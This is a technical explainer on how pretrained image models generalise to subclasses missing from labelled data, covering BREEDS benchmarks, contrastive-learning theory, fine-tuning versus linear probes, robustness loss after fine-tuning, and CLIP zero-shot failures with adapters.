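The main theorem requires every target image to have a much larger share of its links with its own class's source cluster than with any wrong one. Let ρ (which no longer denotes effective robustness) be the smallest share of links that any target image has with its own class's source cluster. Then ρ must be at least c times the largest share that any target image has with a wrong source cluster, and at least cα², where α is the largest share of any image's links that leaves its cluster. A value of c = 8 is enough. The first breed example meets both conditions, since 0.011 is more than both 8 × 0.001 = 0.008 and 8 × 0.02²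 = 0.0032.

Unlike an ordinary linear probe, the classifier in the theorem computes the average features bᵢ of each labelled class and picks the class with the highest score f(x)ᵀΣᵗ⁻¹bᵢ, where Σ = E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] comes from the unlabelled data. With t = 1, this is the comparison with class averages described above. Using a larger t is roughly like taking a random walk of t steps on the graph from a bulldog, say, and asking whether it is more likely to end among Brittanys or Persians. Extra steps reduce the noise that arises because a limited number of features can't reproduce the graph exactly, but after too many steps the starting point hardly affects where the walk ends.

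With K classes, t = ρ/(8α²) and at least twice as many features as clusters, the bound is:

target error ≲ K/(α²γ⁴) · exp(−Ω(ργ²/α²))

Here γ measures how hard it is to cut any cluster into two weakly connected parts. The symbols ≲ and Ω omit constants, so the bound can't predict an accuracy for Living-17. It does show that weak links between bulldogs and Brittanys can be enough, because they only have to exceed a threshold of order α², and α is already small. The theorem also assumes that the source clusters are not far more common than the target clusters in the pretraining data. A second theorem requires only that the links to the right class be stronger on average, by a factor τ, but its bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/τ.

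HaoChen and colleagues tested the classifier on BREEDS after pretraining on unlabeled source and target images together. On Living-17, target accuracy was 54.7% with an ordinary linear probe, 67.4% with the class averages, and 72.0% with the t = 2 version. On Entity-30, it was 46.4%, 62.3%, and 65.1%. Both probe results are lower than those of the ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues trained from scratch (58.2% and 51.2%). The features evidently contained information about the unseen subclasses that the probe didn't use, so good features alone don't guarantee transfer. The theory also assumes frozen features, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning, which can distort them.

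### Label propagation, a stronger assumption

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, had already proved a guarantee for a different method. They pair each source subclass with a target subclass of the same label, and assume that each pair forms one well-connected region, apart from all the others. A "teacher" classifier supplies rough labels for the source. The method then looks for a classifier that agrees with the teacher on the source as far as possible, while giving neighbouring images the same label in both source and target. Labels spread from Brittanys to bulldogs through chains of neighbours. The bound is:

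target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/m

In this formula, c is the factor by which a small part of a region grows when you add its neighbours, and r limits how much more common a region can be in the target than in the source. The teacher's margin, m, is how much more often the teacher gives the right label than any particular wrong one, and μ limits the share of images whose true label differs from that of a close variant. With c = 1.5, r = 1, m = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, the error is at most 8%. This bound applies to the average error over the whole target, so it doesn't rule out the classifier mislabelling some small subclasses completely.

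HaoChen and colleagues say this theory requires Brittanys to be linked more strongly to bulldogs than to Persians, but their own condition doesn't compare those two links. Swapping the 8s and 11s in the first breed table makes the Brittany–Persian link the stronger one, yet a network with three features still keeps the dog–cat direction and classifies bulldogs correctly.

Label propagation still works well on subclasses. On Entity-30, Cai and colleagues started from pretrained features and compared training on the source alone with FixMatch, a method that also rewards consistent predictions on unlabelled target images. FixMatch raised target accuracy from 56.7% to 72.6% and lowered source accuracy by one point. They also proved a version for a source and target that have no direct links but connect through a third, larger unlabelled dataset. That is closer to web-scale pretraining, where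 photographs of many other breeds could connect Brittanys to bulldogs.

### What the pretraining data must contain

Both theories assume that the unlabelled data include the target subclasses. If pretraining includes no bulldogs, the graph has no bulldog vertices, and the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues implies nothing about where the network will place them. Shen and colleagues varied exactly this. They pretrained with SwAV, a contrastive method, on different parts of each benchmark, and always used labels from the source subclasses only:

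| Unlabelled pretraining images | Living-17 target accuracy (%) | Entity-30 target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch, strong augmentation) | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Source subclasses | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| Target subclasses | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| Both | 75.1 | 62.0 |
| A larger collection covering both | 82.0 | 65.9 |

Pretraining on the source subclasses alone brought no benefit, while pretraining on the target subclasses did about 8 points better. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because BREEDS puts half of its subclasses on each side. This is the most direct evidence that exposure to the subclass matters, and it agrees with Su and colleagues' control experiment, in which pretraining without the unseen subclasses left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. The last row is harder to interpret, because the extra images may include intermediate examples that connect the subclasses,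 or may just improve the features in general.

Shen and colleagues also estimated the strength of the links by training classifiers to tell two groups of altered images apart. They treated a high error rate as a sign of strong links. On Living-17, the error was 36.6% for source and target images of the same superclass, 21.4% for images of different superclasses that were both source or both target, and 19.6% for images that differed in both respects. This order matches HaoChen and colleagues' assumption, and the stronger assumption also holds. On DomainNet, where the shift is between styles such as sketches and photographs, the corresponding figures were 27.4%, 32.9% and 25.1%, so the stronger assumption fails. These error rates are only a proxy for edge weights, and can't confirm that the links differ by a factor of eight.

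Shen and colleagues also tested whether the links cause the transfer. For four Living-17 classes, they pretrained only on the images that a classifier could most confidently assign to the source or the target, which removed the images most likely to connect the two. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. The features also had roughly the geometry of the square. Linear classifiers for the same superclass, trained separately on source and target, had an average cosine similarity of 0.40, while their similarity to a classifier separating source from target was below 0.02.

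All of this concerns subclasses outside the labelled data. When the problem is a bias within those data, pretraining may help much less.

### When captions take the place of crops

CLIP's positive pairs are images and their captions. If some captions call a bulldog a dog, they link the picture directly to the label, and its visual resemblance to a Brittany matters less. A measurement by Shen and colleagues is consistent with this. When they repeated the DomainNet estimates by fine-tuning CLIP, images of one class in two styles became harder to tell apart (4.6% error) than images of two classes in one style (1.4%). Without CLIP, the order was reversed. They suggest that captions may describe the class more often than the style.

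Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed caption-based training with linear encoders. After training, the similarity between an image with features z and a text with features z′ is approximately Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼzᵢz′ⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance between feature i in the training images and feature j in their captions. The content of the captions therefore determines which features affect the similarity.

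Contrastive training with captions can help in two ways. The first applies when the object varies a lot and its background hardly varies, as with cows on grass. Supervised training then relies on the grass, and its accuracy is at most one third on images where the background is misleading. Contrastive training reaches 69% on those images in one version of the model, because it also has to match each cow with its own caption rather than another cow's.

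The second concerns details that captions mention in other classes. If every photograph labelled "tree" has green leaves, a supervised model may treat green as part of being a tree. A caption that mentions a bare tree behind a wolf provides evidence against this. In the model there are 2M classes, a misleading feature a times as strong as the true one, and features of relative strength b when they appear in other classes. Captions always mention the feature that defines the class, and mention each other feature with probability π. Accuracy after the shift is 100% if π is above the following threshold, and at most 50% if it is below:

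π* = ((1 + b)a² − 1 + b) / ((1 − b)b²(M − 1))

With a = 2, b = 1/3 and 254 classes, π* = 1/2, so captions would have to mention each secondary detail more than half the time. Captions that only repeat the label bring no benefit. In experiments on two captioned datasets, Xue and colleagues likewise found that replacing the captions with labels alone made the models less robust on shifted versions of ImageNet.

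The analysis concerns misleading features, not unseen subclasses, but the second mechanism plausibly applies to unseen subclasses too. Captions about white wolves and white horses could help a model learn that a bear's colour isn't what makes it a bear. Xue and colleagues stress that their result is for zero-shot classification, and that training a linear probe on labelled images brings back the weaknesses of supervised learning.

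### Features that pretraining leaves out

The theory so far assumes that pretraining keeps the features that a later task needs. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that supervised pretraining can lose them even if the pretraining data included the later task. Their counterexample has two features and four points. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are labeled +1, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) are labeled −1. Each of four tasks uses three of the points, and pretraining mixes all four.

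No straight line classifies all four points correctly. The best one misclassifies the least common point and needs only one of the two features to classify the other three. Ordinary training tends to discard features that don't reduce the training error, so the network may keep only that feature. A linear probe can then get at most 75% right on the two tasks that depend on the other feature, although a network trained directly on either task would get 100%.

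In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues compared one ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet for 450,000 steps, with five trained for 80,000 steps each from different random seeds. They joined the features of the five and fitted a linear probe. ImageNet accuracy was about the same (78.4% for the single network and 77.8% for the five), but on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, the five reached 46.2%, compared with 33.7% for the single network. Each network had apparently dropped features that some of the others kept. Five networks also give the probe more features, but in an earlier experiment by Zhang and Bottou, one wide network with as many parameters as four joined ones showed no such gain. These tests show that pretraining can miss useful features. They don't measure how often this causes errors on unseen subclasses, because the probes are trained with labels for the new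 task.

Contrastive pretraining can also lose features if the network produces too few. Exchanging the 8s and 11s in the breed graph gives the labelled–unlabelled direction the second-largest eigenvalue, 0.982, and the dog–cat direction the third-largest, 0.976. A network with only two features would then drop the dog–cat direction and could not distinguish Brittanys from Persians. The theorem of HaoChen and colleagues excludes this case by requiring twice as many features as clusters. Their network produces 1,024 features, more than enough for the 68 subclasses of Living-17. A web-scale collection surely contains more than 512 kinds of thing, so the theorem would not cover a network of that width pretrained on the web.

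## How much of the unseen-subclass gap closes after adaptation

Kumar and colleagues measured how much of the 34-point gap on Living-17 a real pretrained network closes, which can't be predicted from theory alone. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, and adapted it to Living-17 and Entity-30.

They compared fine-tuning, a linear probe, and a two-step method that fits a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. The two-step method differs from ordinary fine-tuning mainly in its starting point, since ordinary fine-tuning starts with a random last layer. They chose learning rates and regularisation by accuracy on source images, and averaged results over three runs. The rows for training from scratch are the ResNet-50 results of Santurkar and colleagues.

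| Task | Method | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Subclass gap (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | From scratch | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | – |
| Living-17 | Fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 | 19.3 | 44% |
| Living-17 | Linear probe | 96.5 | 82.2 | 14.3 | 58% |
| Living-17 | Probe, then fine-tune | 97.8 | 82.6 | 15.2 | 56% |
| Entity-30 | From scratch | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | – |
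| Entity-30 | Fine-tuning | 93.6 | 60.7 | 32.9 | 14% |
| Entity-30 | Linear probe | 90.6 | 63.2 | 27.4 | 28% |
| Entity-30 | Probe, then fine-tune | 93.7 | 62.3 | 31.4 | 18% |

The best method closes over half of the gap on Living-17 but less than a third on Entity-30. The probe leads on Entity-30 with a gap 4 points smaller than the two-step method's, but 3.1 of those points come from the probe's lower source accuracy, and the remaining 0.9 is within the variation between runs. Comparing error rates on the target avoids this problem. The two-step method lowers the error rate from 41.8% to 17.4% on Living-17, a 58% reduction, and the probe lowers it from 48.8% to 36.8% on Entity-30, a 25% reduction.

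Any more accurate classifier would achieve some of the gain on Living-17. On the slope-1 baseline used earlier, a network trained from scratch with 97.1% source accuracy would reach about 75% on the target, so fine-tuning has an effective robustness of about 3 points, compared with 4 for the two-step method and 10 for the probe. These figures are rough because the baseline rests on one model and an assumed slope, but a slope of 0.9 gives the same ranking. The two-step network is still the better choice of classifier, because it is at least as accurate as the probe on both source and target.

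The training recipe also accounts for some of the improvement. Shen and colleagues reached 63.3% on the target with stronger augmentation and no pretraining, so about 5 of the 24 points gained may not need pretraining.

More importantly, the pretraining photographs included every target subclass. Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that the benefit may be much smaller for a subclass that is also missing from the pretraining data.

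### Why Entity-30 is harder

Entity-30's superclasses are broader than Living-17's because they are one level higher in the corrected WordNet hierarchy. In Living-17, a network that has learned "bear" from two kinds of bear only has to recognise two more kinds with much the same shape. In Entity-30, it learns "tool" from quills, combination locks, padlocks and screws, and then has to apply the label to fountain pens, screwdrivers, shovels and torches. The target subclasses for "footwear" include knee pads and Christmas stockings.

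Good features may group shovels with other shovels without placing them near padlocks. HaoChen and colleagues' condition is that a target subclass is linked most strongly to the source subclasses of its own superclass. This is plausible for polar bears, but Entity-30 counts corn as a fruit, and corn probably looks more like the zucchini and cucumbers among the source vegetables than like strawberries and pineapples. Better visual features might even make a model more likely to misclassify corn as a vegetable.

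Some superclasses are easier. For "carnivore", the source subclasses are three dogs and a ferret, and the target subclasses are four more dogs. Santurkar and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy varied widely between superclasses, while source accuracy was fairly even. They couldn't tell whether the superclasses with the largest drops were broader or the models were more sensitive to change within them.

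Odd groupings don't explain all of the remaining gap. When Kumar and colleagues chose the probe's regularisation strength by target accuracy instead of source accuracy, its target accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.2% on Entity-30, but by only 0.2 points on Living-17. So for Entity-30, the pretrained features supported a better classifier than the one chosen by source accuracy. Finding it required information about the target, which a developer wouldn't have for a truly unforeseen subclass. Cai and colleagues' training on unlabelled target images also required such information.

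### CLIP on Living-17, and newer models

Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 as its image network and one with a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| CLIP model | Method | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Subclass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning | 94.7 | 67.3 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Linear probe | 94.7 | 78.6 | 16.1 |
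| ResNet-50 | Probe, then fine-tune | 95.6 | 77.0 | 18.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuning | 97.8 | 81.5 | 16.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Linear probe | 97.5 | 87.6 | 9.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Probe, then fine-tune | 98.0 | 86.1 | 11.9 |

With a probe, the transformer's gap is 9.9 points, less than a third of the ResNet-50's gap without pretraining. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But architecture alone probably doesn't explain the smaller gap, since a vision transformer did worse than a ResNet-50 when Su and colleagues trained both from scratch.

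The two pretrained ResNet-50s, CLIP and MoCo-v2, are easier to compare. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million captioned images and MoCo-v2 on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, yet the probe on CLIP's features scored 3.6 points lower on the target subclasses. The benchmark also comes from ImageNet, which gave MoCo-v2 an advantage. Pretraining data that closely match the task can apparently make up for a much smaller quantity, although the two models also had different training objectives.

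The CLIP transformer's 87.6% may understate what current models can do, because CLIP dates from 2021 and stronger image models have since appeared. A search of arXiv found no accuracy figures on held-out BREEDS subclasses for DINOv2 or DINOv3, which Meta trained on images without labels, or for SigLIP 2, which Google trained on captioned images. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, a recent study, does use Living-17 and Entity-30, but its diffusion models had no pretraining.

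### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can change everything that a probe can change, and more, so its lower target accuracy needs an explanation. Kumar and colleagues attribute it to feature distortion. They analyse a linear network f(x) = vᵀBx, in which the matrix B turns an input x into features and v is the last layer. For one training example with correct output y and loss L = (vᵀBx − y)², the gradient with respect to B is:

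∂L/∂B = 2(vᵀBx − y) · vxᵀ

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the gradient multiplied by u is zero, so training never changes Bu, the features for that direction. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only for directions that occur in the training data. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the correct score for "bear" is 20x₁ + 20x₂. The labelled black bears and sloth bears vary only along x₁, while polar bears also vary along x₂. Pretraining has produced a single feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, which has the right proportions and only needs scaling.

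- A linear probe keeps the feature and learns v = 20/3, which fits the labelled bears. The network computes 20x₁ + 20x₂ and is right about polar bears too.
- Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes both v and the feature's weight on x₁, here called b. With very small steps, b² − v² keeps its initial value of 9. Training ends when vb = 20, at b = 5 and v = 4. The weight on x₂ is still 3, so the network computes 4(5x₁ + 3x₂) = 20x₁ + 12x₂.
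- The two-step method starts fine-tuning from v = 20/3. The training error is already zero, so nothing moves.

The fine-tuned network fits the labelled bears perfectly but gives x₂ a weight of 12 instead of 20. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because the weight on x₂ is always 3v and v rises from 0 to 4 during fine-tuning.

The probe does well here only because the pretrained feature is good. If the feature were 3x₁ + 9x₂, the probe would learn 20x₁ + 60x₂ and fine-tuning would learn 20x₁ + 36x₂. Both would give the wrong output for polar bears, but fine-tuning would be closer.

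The general theorem puts a lower limit on the target loss throughout fine-tuning:

√L_target ≥ √λ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here w contains the weights of the correct linear rule, k is the number of features, and ε is an upper bound on the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. The angle θ is the largest between the directions the pretrained features use and those missing from the training data. The smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] on the target is λ, which is positive only if the target data vary in every direction. The quantity φ measures how far the initial last layer v₀ is from the ideal one v*, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|.

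The guaranteed loss is highest when ε is small and φ is large, which is the case of good features with a random last layer. Starting from a good last layer makes φ small and removes this guaranteed loss. In a second theorem, which compares the two methods directly, the probe's target loss becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. On source data, fine-tuning has the lower loss because it can correct imperfect features where it has examples.

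### Testing the explanation

If this account is right, fine-tuning should lose its disadvantage when the features are poor or the shift is small. Kumar and colleagues tested both cases. For poorer features, they used a network from MoCo-v1, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse than that of its successor, MoCo-v2. On Living-17, fine-tuning this network gave 96% accuracy on the source and 71% on the target, compared with 92% and 66% for a probe. For a small shift, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in a similar way, where fine-tuning scored 92.3% and a probe scored 82.7%.

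Across all ten shifted test sets, most of which don't involve subclasses, average accuracy was 59.3% with fine-tuning, 66.2% with a probe and 68.9% with the two-step method. In another test, the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning were chosen by target accuracy, which no developer could do in practice. Fine-tuning then reached 78.6% on the Living-17 target, still below the probe, so ordinary overfitting to the source doesn't fully explain its lower accuracy.

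A more direct test measured how far each image's features moved during fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. Source features moved farther, which fits the theory, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features for directions missing from the source data don't move at all. Polar bears presumably share most of their visual features with other bears, so few of the directions that matter for them are entirely new.

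The two-step method moved the features about a twentieth as far, by 0.0011 for source images and 0.0009 for target images. This is good evidence that large changes to pretrained features are harmful. It is weaker evidence for the specific mechanism, in which source-image features move and target-image features stay behind.

### Keeping what pretraining provided

Other ways of limiting the change also help. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on Living-17, ordinary fine-tuning scored about 78% on the target. Giving the last layer a learning rate ten times that of the other layers raised this to 80.4%, and penalising distance from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. Side-tuning, which freezes the pretrained network and trains a second one beside it, reached 81.0% but had lower source accuracy. None of these matched the two-step method's 82.6%.

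Robustness can also decline gradually during fine-tuning. According to Kumar and colleagues, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen et al., 2021) found that accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution kept rising while accuracy under shift levelled off. Effective robustness must then fall, because the baseline prediction for accuracy under shift rises with standard accuracy.

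Another remedy is to mix the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed this for CLIP in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021). They average each weight of the zero-shot model with the same weight of its fine-tuned version:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_zero-shot + α · θ_fine-tuned

Setting α to 0 gives the original model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Values in between can keep much of the accuracy gained on the task while losing less under distribution shift, but someone has to choose α. Kumar and colleagues thought the method was promising for their own datasets but didn't test it on BREEDS.

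Changing the fine-tuning objective can also improve this trade-off. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted polynomials to a network's outputs along straight lines between pairs of training images, and penalised high-degree terms. When they fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the penalty raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.4% to 82.2% and average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 53.7% to 55.3%. With weight averaging, the penalised models were better at every value of α. None of the five test sets contains unseen subclasses.

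### More pretraining data, more to lose

Fine-tuning can do far more damage than it did on BREEDS. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-RIB benchmark from eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on each version separately and measured the average change in its accuracy on the other seven.

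A ViT-B/16 pretrained only on ImageNet, with labels and strong augmentation, gained 1.3 points on average, while one pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, lost 38.1. CLIP models with the smaller ViT-B/32 network lost 7.3 points when pretrained on 100 million images, 23.8 on 400 million and 33.0 on two billion.

In a further experiment, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 models on StanfordCars, a dataset of 196 kinds of car, and then tested them on the shifted ImageNet sets:

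| Pretraining data | Average shifted accuracy before (%) | Average shifted accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 38.6 | 28.6 |
| LAION-400M | 42.6 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 41.4 | 3.9 |
| LAION-2B | 48.7 | 4.8 |

The model with the most pretraining data was the best before fine-tuning and one of the two worst afterwards. However, this experiment measures how much a model forgets when it learns a different task, not an unseen-subclass gap. The models were fine-tuned to tell cars apart and then tested on ImageNet's categories, most of which have nothing to do with cars. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell, from 66.6% to 6.8% for the LAION-2B model.

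The size of the loss also depends heavily on the optimiser and learning rate used for fine-tuning. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, the average loss of the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8, but the LAION-2B and OpenAI models were still the two least robust of their size.

Results from separate studies of CLIP's ViT-B/16 also suggest that the fine-tuning recipe matters. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, Hwang and colleagues measured 73.5% accuracy for the zero-shot model. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the model scored 65.3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 52.4% in Kumar and colleagues', although the two fine-tuned versions had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet itself.

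A random last layer can't be the main cause of the collapse in Hwang and colleagues' main experiments, because those models had all been fine-tuned on ImageNet first and their last layers already fitted its classes. As expected, fitting a probe before fine-tuning hardly helped, and the LAION-2B model still lost 37.1 points. Weight averaging reduced the drop to 21.6 points, and training only the last layer reduced it to 2.0.

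The cause of the accuracy drop is unclear. Small fine-tuning sets made it worse, but the models that lost most weren't the quickest to fit the new data. Fine-tuning changed one layer's outputs especially strongly, yet freezing that layer increased the drop to 50.1 points. Newer caption-trained models have the same weakness. SigLIP 2 lost 25.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 3.1 when fine-tuning penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for its earlier learning.

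This pattern is much milder on Living-17. Target accuracy is 4.4 points lower with fine-tuning than with a probe for the MoCo-v2 ResNet-50, and 11.3 points lower for the CLIP ResNet-50. The fine-tuned CLIP network still classifies 67.3% of the target images correctly, 9 points more than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

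## Zero-shot models and the subclasses a class name misses

Zero-shot classification leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so it avoids the damage fine-tuning can do. It also uses no labelled images, so there is no labelled training set that could omit a subclass. But the classifier's only information about a class is its name, and a name such as "ape" may fit some subclasses much better than others.

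### One vector per class

To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its vector u with a vector v_c for each class name c, and picks the class with the largest cosine, v_c · u (both vectors are scaled to length one). Users often put the name into many templates ("a photo of a pear", "a drawing of a pear") and average the results, but that still leaves one vector per class. A photograph of an ape gets the right label only if, for every other class c:

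(v_ape − v_c) · u > 0

Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Diversity*, argue that a varied class often can't meet this condition for all its members. CLIP's cosines mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so small differences decide the label. Here are some invented values for two apes in Living-17:

| Name | Photograph of a gorilla | Photograph of a gibbon |
|---|---|---|
| "ape" | 0.27 | 0.22 |
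| "monkey" | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| "gibbon" | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The image is closest to the name "gibbon", but the task's only class names are "ape" and "monkey", so the classifier labels the gibbon a monkey.

Zero-shot models can be much less accurate on some subclasses than on others. Moayeri and colleagues found zero-shot accuracies of 14% on gibbons and 93.5% on the other apes. Accuracy was 52.0% on Arctic foxes, which can look more like typical wolves than typical foxes, and 84.5% on typical foxes. It was 46% on king penguins and 96% on birds as a whole.

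A linear probe also has one vector per class, but training adjusts all the vectors together, using labelled images of every class. The text network computes each vector from one class name alone. To measure the resulting bias, Moayeri and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's features with Arctic foxes under-represented among the fox images. The zero-shot classifier was about as biased against Arctic foxes as a classifier trained on fox images of which only 3% showed Arctic foxes. Relying on a class name can therefore disadvantage a subclass as much as being rare in labelled data does.

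Trained classifiers also have this problem to some extent. On ImageNet, classes with more varied images had lower accuracy with all three classifiers in the study, two of which learned their class vectors from labels. The correlations between variety and accuracy ranged from −0.28 to −0.72, depending on the classifier and on which model's features were used to measure variety.

### Eleven models on nine benchmarks

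Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, looked for such failures across 11 pretrained models and nine benchmarks. They used seven CLIP models, two models of a similar design called CLOOB, and two GPT-Neo language models for the two text benchmarks. The groups are subclasses in some benchmarks, while in others they differ in background, world region or image source dataset.

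On most benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy on the worst group was far below the average. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the gap was 55.6 points on Waterbirds and 66.3 points on Non-living-26. It was only 2.7 points on the FMoW satellite images, but accuracy there was low in every region, averaging 13.2% overall and 10.5% in the worst region.

The widest gaps were on Living-17, where each of the 68 subclasses was a group:

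| Method | ResNet-50, average (%) | ResNet-50, worst subclass (%) | ViT-L/14, average (%) | ViT-L/14, worst subclass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, superclass names | 86.7 | 6.0 | 86.6 | 4.0 |
| Zero-shot, subclass names in the prompts | 90.6 | 30.0 | 96.6 | 48.0 |
| Linear probe | 90.8 | 53.3 | 98.6 | 84.0 |

With only superclass names in the prompts, the much larger ViT-L/14 did no better than the ResNet-50, with an average error of 13.4% compared with 13.3%. Adding subclass names reduced the error to 3.4% for the ViT-L/14 but only to 9.4% for the ResNet-50. The larger model also had better features, since a linear probe on them made errors on 1.4% of images, compared with 9.2% for the smaller model. It had evidently learned more about the subclasses and their names, but its accuracy with superclass names was no more even across subclasses.

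Larger models did help on some other benchmarks. On CIFAR-10.02, which combines two collections of the same ten classes, worst-group accuracy rose from 39.1% with the ResNet-50 to 72.0% with ViT-L/14. On Waterbirds, however, it fell from 36.6% to 25.7%.

### How far to trust a worst case

Zhang and Ré put every group into the training, validation and test data, so the probe results in the table don't test unseen subclasses. Their appendix lists at least 1,009 images for each Living-17 subclass. (It also mentions adding only 5% of the images from each target subclass, but that would have left some groups with fewer than a hundred.) The 84.0% therefore shows what the features allow when the labels cover every subclass. In Kumar and colleagues' held-out tests, the probe had no labels for the target subclasses.

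The minimum accuracy over 68 subclasses is also a noisy statistic. Santurkar and colleagues kept ImageNet's own training and test split, which has 50 test images per subclass. The worst-subclass accuracies of 6.0% and 4.0% therefore correspond to three and two correct images, a difference of one image. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error for a single subclass is about 7 points.

But chance can't explain figures this low. If every subclass had a true accuracy of 87%, the lowest accuracy measured across 68 subclasses, with 50 images each, would typically be around 75%. The choice of template probably doesn't explain them either, because Zhang and Ré tried several and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

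The labels raise a more serious doubt. Zhang and Ré don't name the failing subclass. It could plausibly be gibbons, which other models classified with 14% accuracy in tests by Moayeri and colleagues. Gibbons are apes, so labelling one a monkey is a real error. It could also be coyotes, which Living-17 puts under "wolf". Few people would call a coyote a wolf, and captions probably seldom do. If coyotes are the worst subclass, the 4.0% figure reflects WordNet's hierarchy more than the model's ability.

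An average over several of the worst subclasses is more stable. Moayeri and colleagues report accuracy on the worst tenth of Living-17's subclasses, which is about seven of them. Averaged over CLIP's ViT-B/16 and BLIP-2, a newer model that combines image and language networks, zero-shot accuracy was 54.7% on these subclasses and 93.0% overall, so the weakness isn't limited to one odd label.

### Adapters

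The strong probe results suggest that the image features contain most of the necessary information and that the class names use it badly. An adapter is a way of correcting this with labelled images while leaving CLIP itself frozen. It is a small two-layer network that transforms the image vector before the comparison with the class names:

f(u) = W₂ᵀ max(0, W₁ᵀu)

Ordinary training moves f(u) towards the vector of the correct class name and away from the others. Zhang and Ré observed that this may fail to bring the groups of a class together, especially if some are rare. Their contrastive adapter adds a second objective. It starts from an image that zero-shot classification gets wrong, called the anchor, such as a gibbon labelled "monkey". The positives p are P images of the same class that zero-shot classification gets right, and the negatives m are images of other classes that lie close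 to the anchor. With all outputs scaled to length one and a temperature τ, the loss for anchor u is:

ℓ(u) = −(1/P) Σₚ log [ exp(f(u)·f(p)/τ) / ( exp(f(u)·f(p)/τ) + Σₘ exp(f(u)·f(m)/τ) ) ]

Minimising it moves the gibbon closer to the other apes and away from similar-looking monkeys. The next table gives worst-group accuracy on all nine benchmarks, using CLIP's ResNet-50 for images and the larger GPT-Neo model for text.

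| Benchmark | Zero-shot (%) | Linear probe (%) | Ordinary adapter (%) | Contrastive adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6 | 7.9 | 60.8 | 83.7 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 74.0 | 11.9 | 36.1 | 90.0 |
| Living-17 | 6.0 | 53.3 | 70.7 | 62.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 61.3 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | 31.4 | 44.0 | 68.2 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1 | 51.3 | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 10.5 | 21.6 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
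| Amazon (product reviews) | 79.4 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 16.0 | 46.7 | 32.1 | 50.1 |

The contrastive adapter is the only one of the three trained methods that beats zero-shot classification everywhere. Its advantage is largest on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a biased training set makes the linear probe worse than zero-shot classification. On Living-17, an ordinary adapter did better, with 70.7% on the worst subclass and 94.0% on average, compared with 62.0% and 90.9% for the contrastive adapter. With ViT-L/14, the ordinary adapter reached 82.7% on the worst subclass and the contrastive adapter 80.0%, both below the linear probe's 84.0%.

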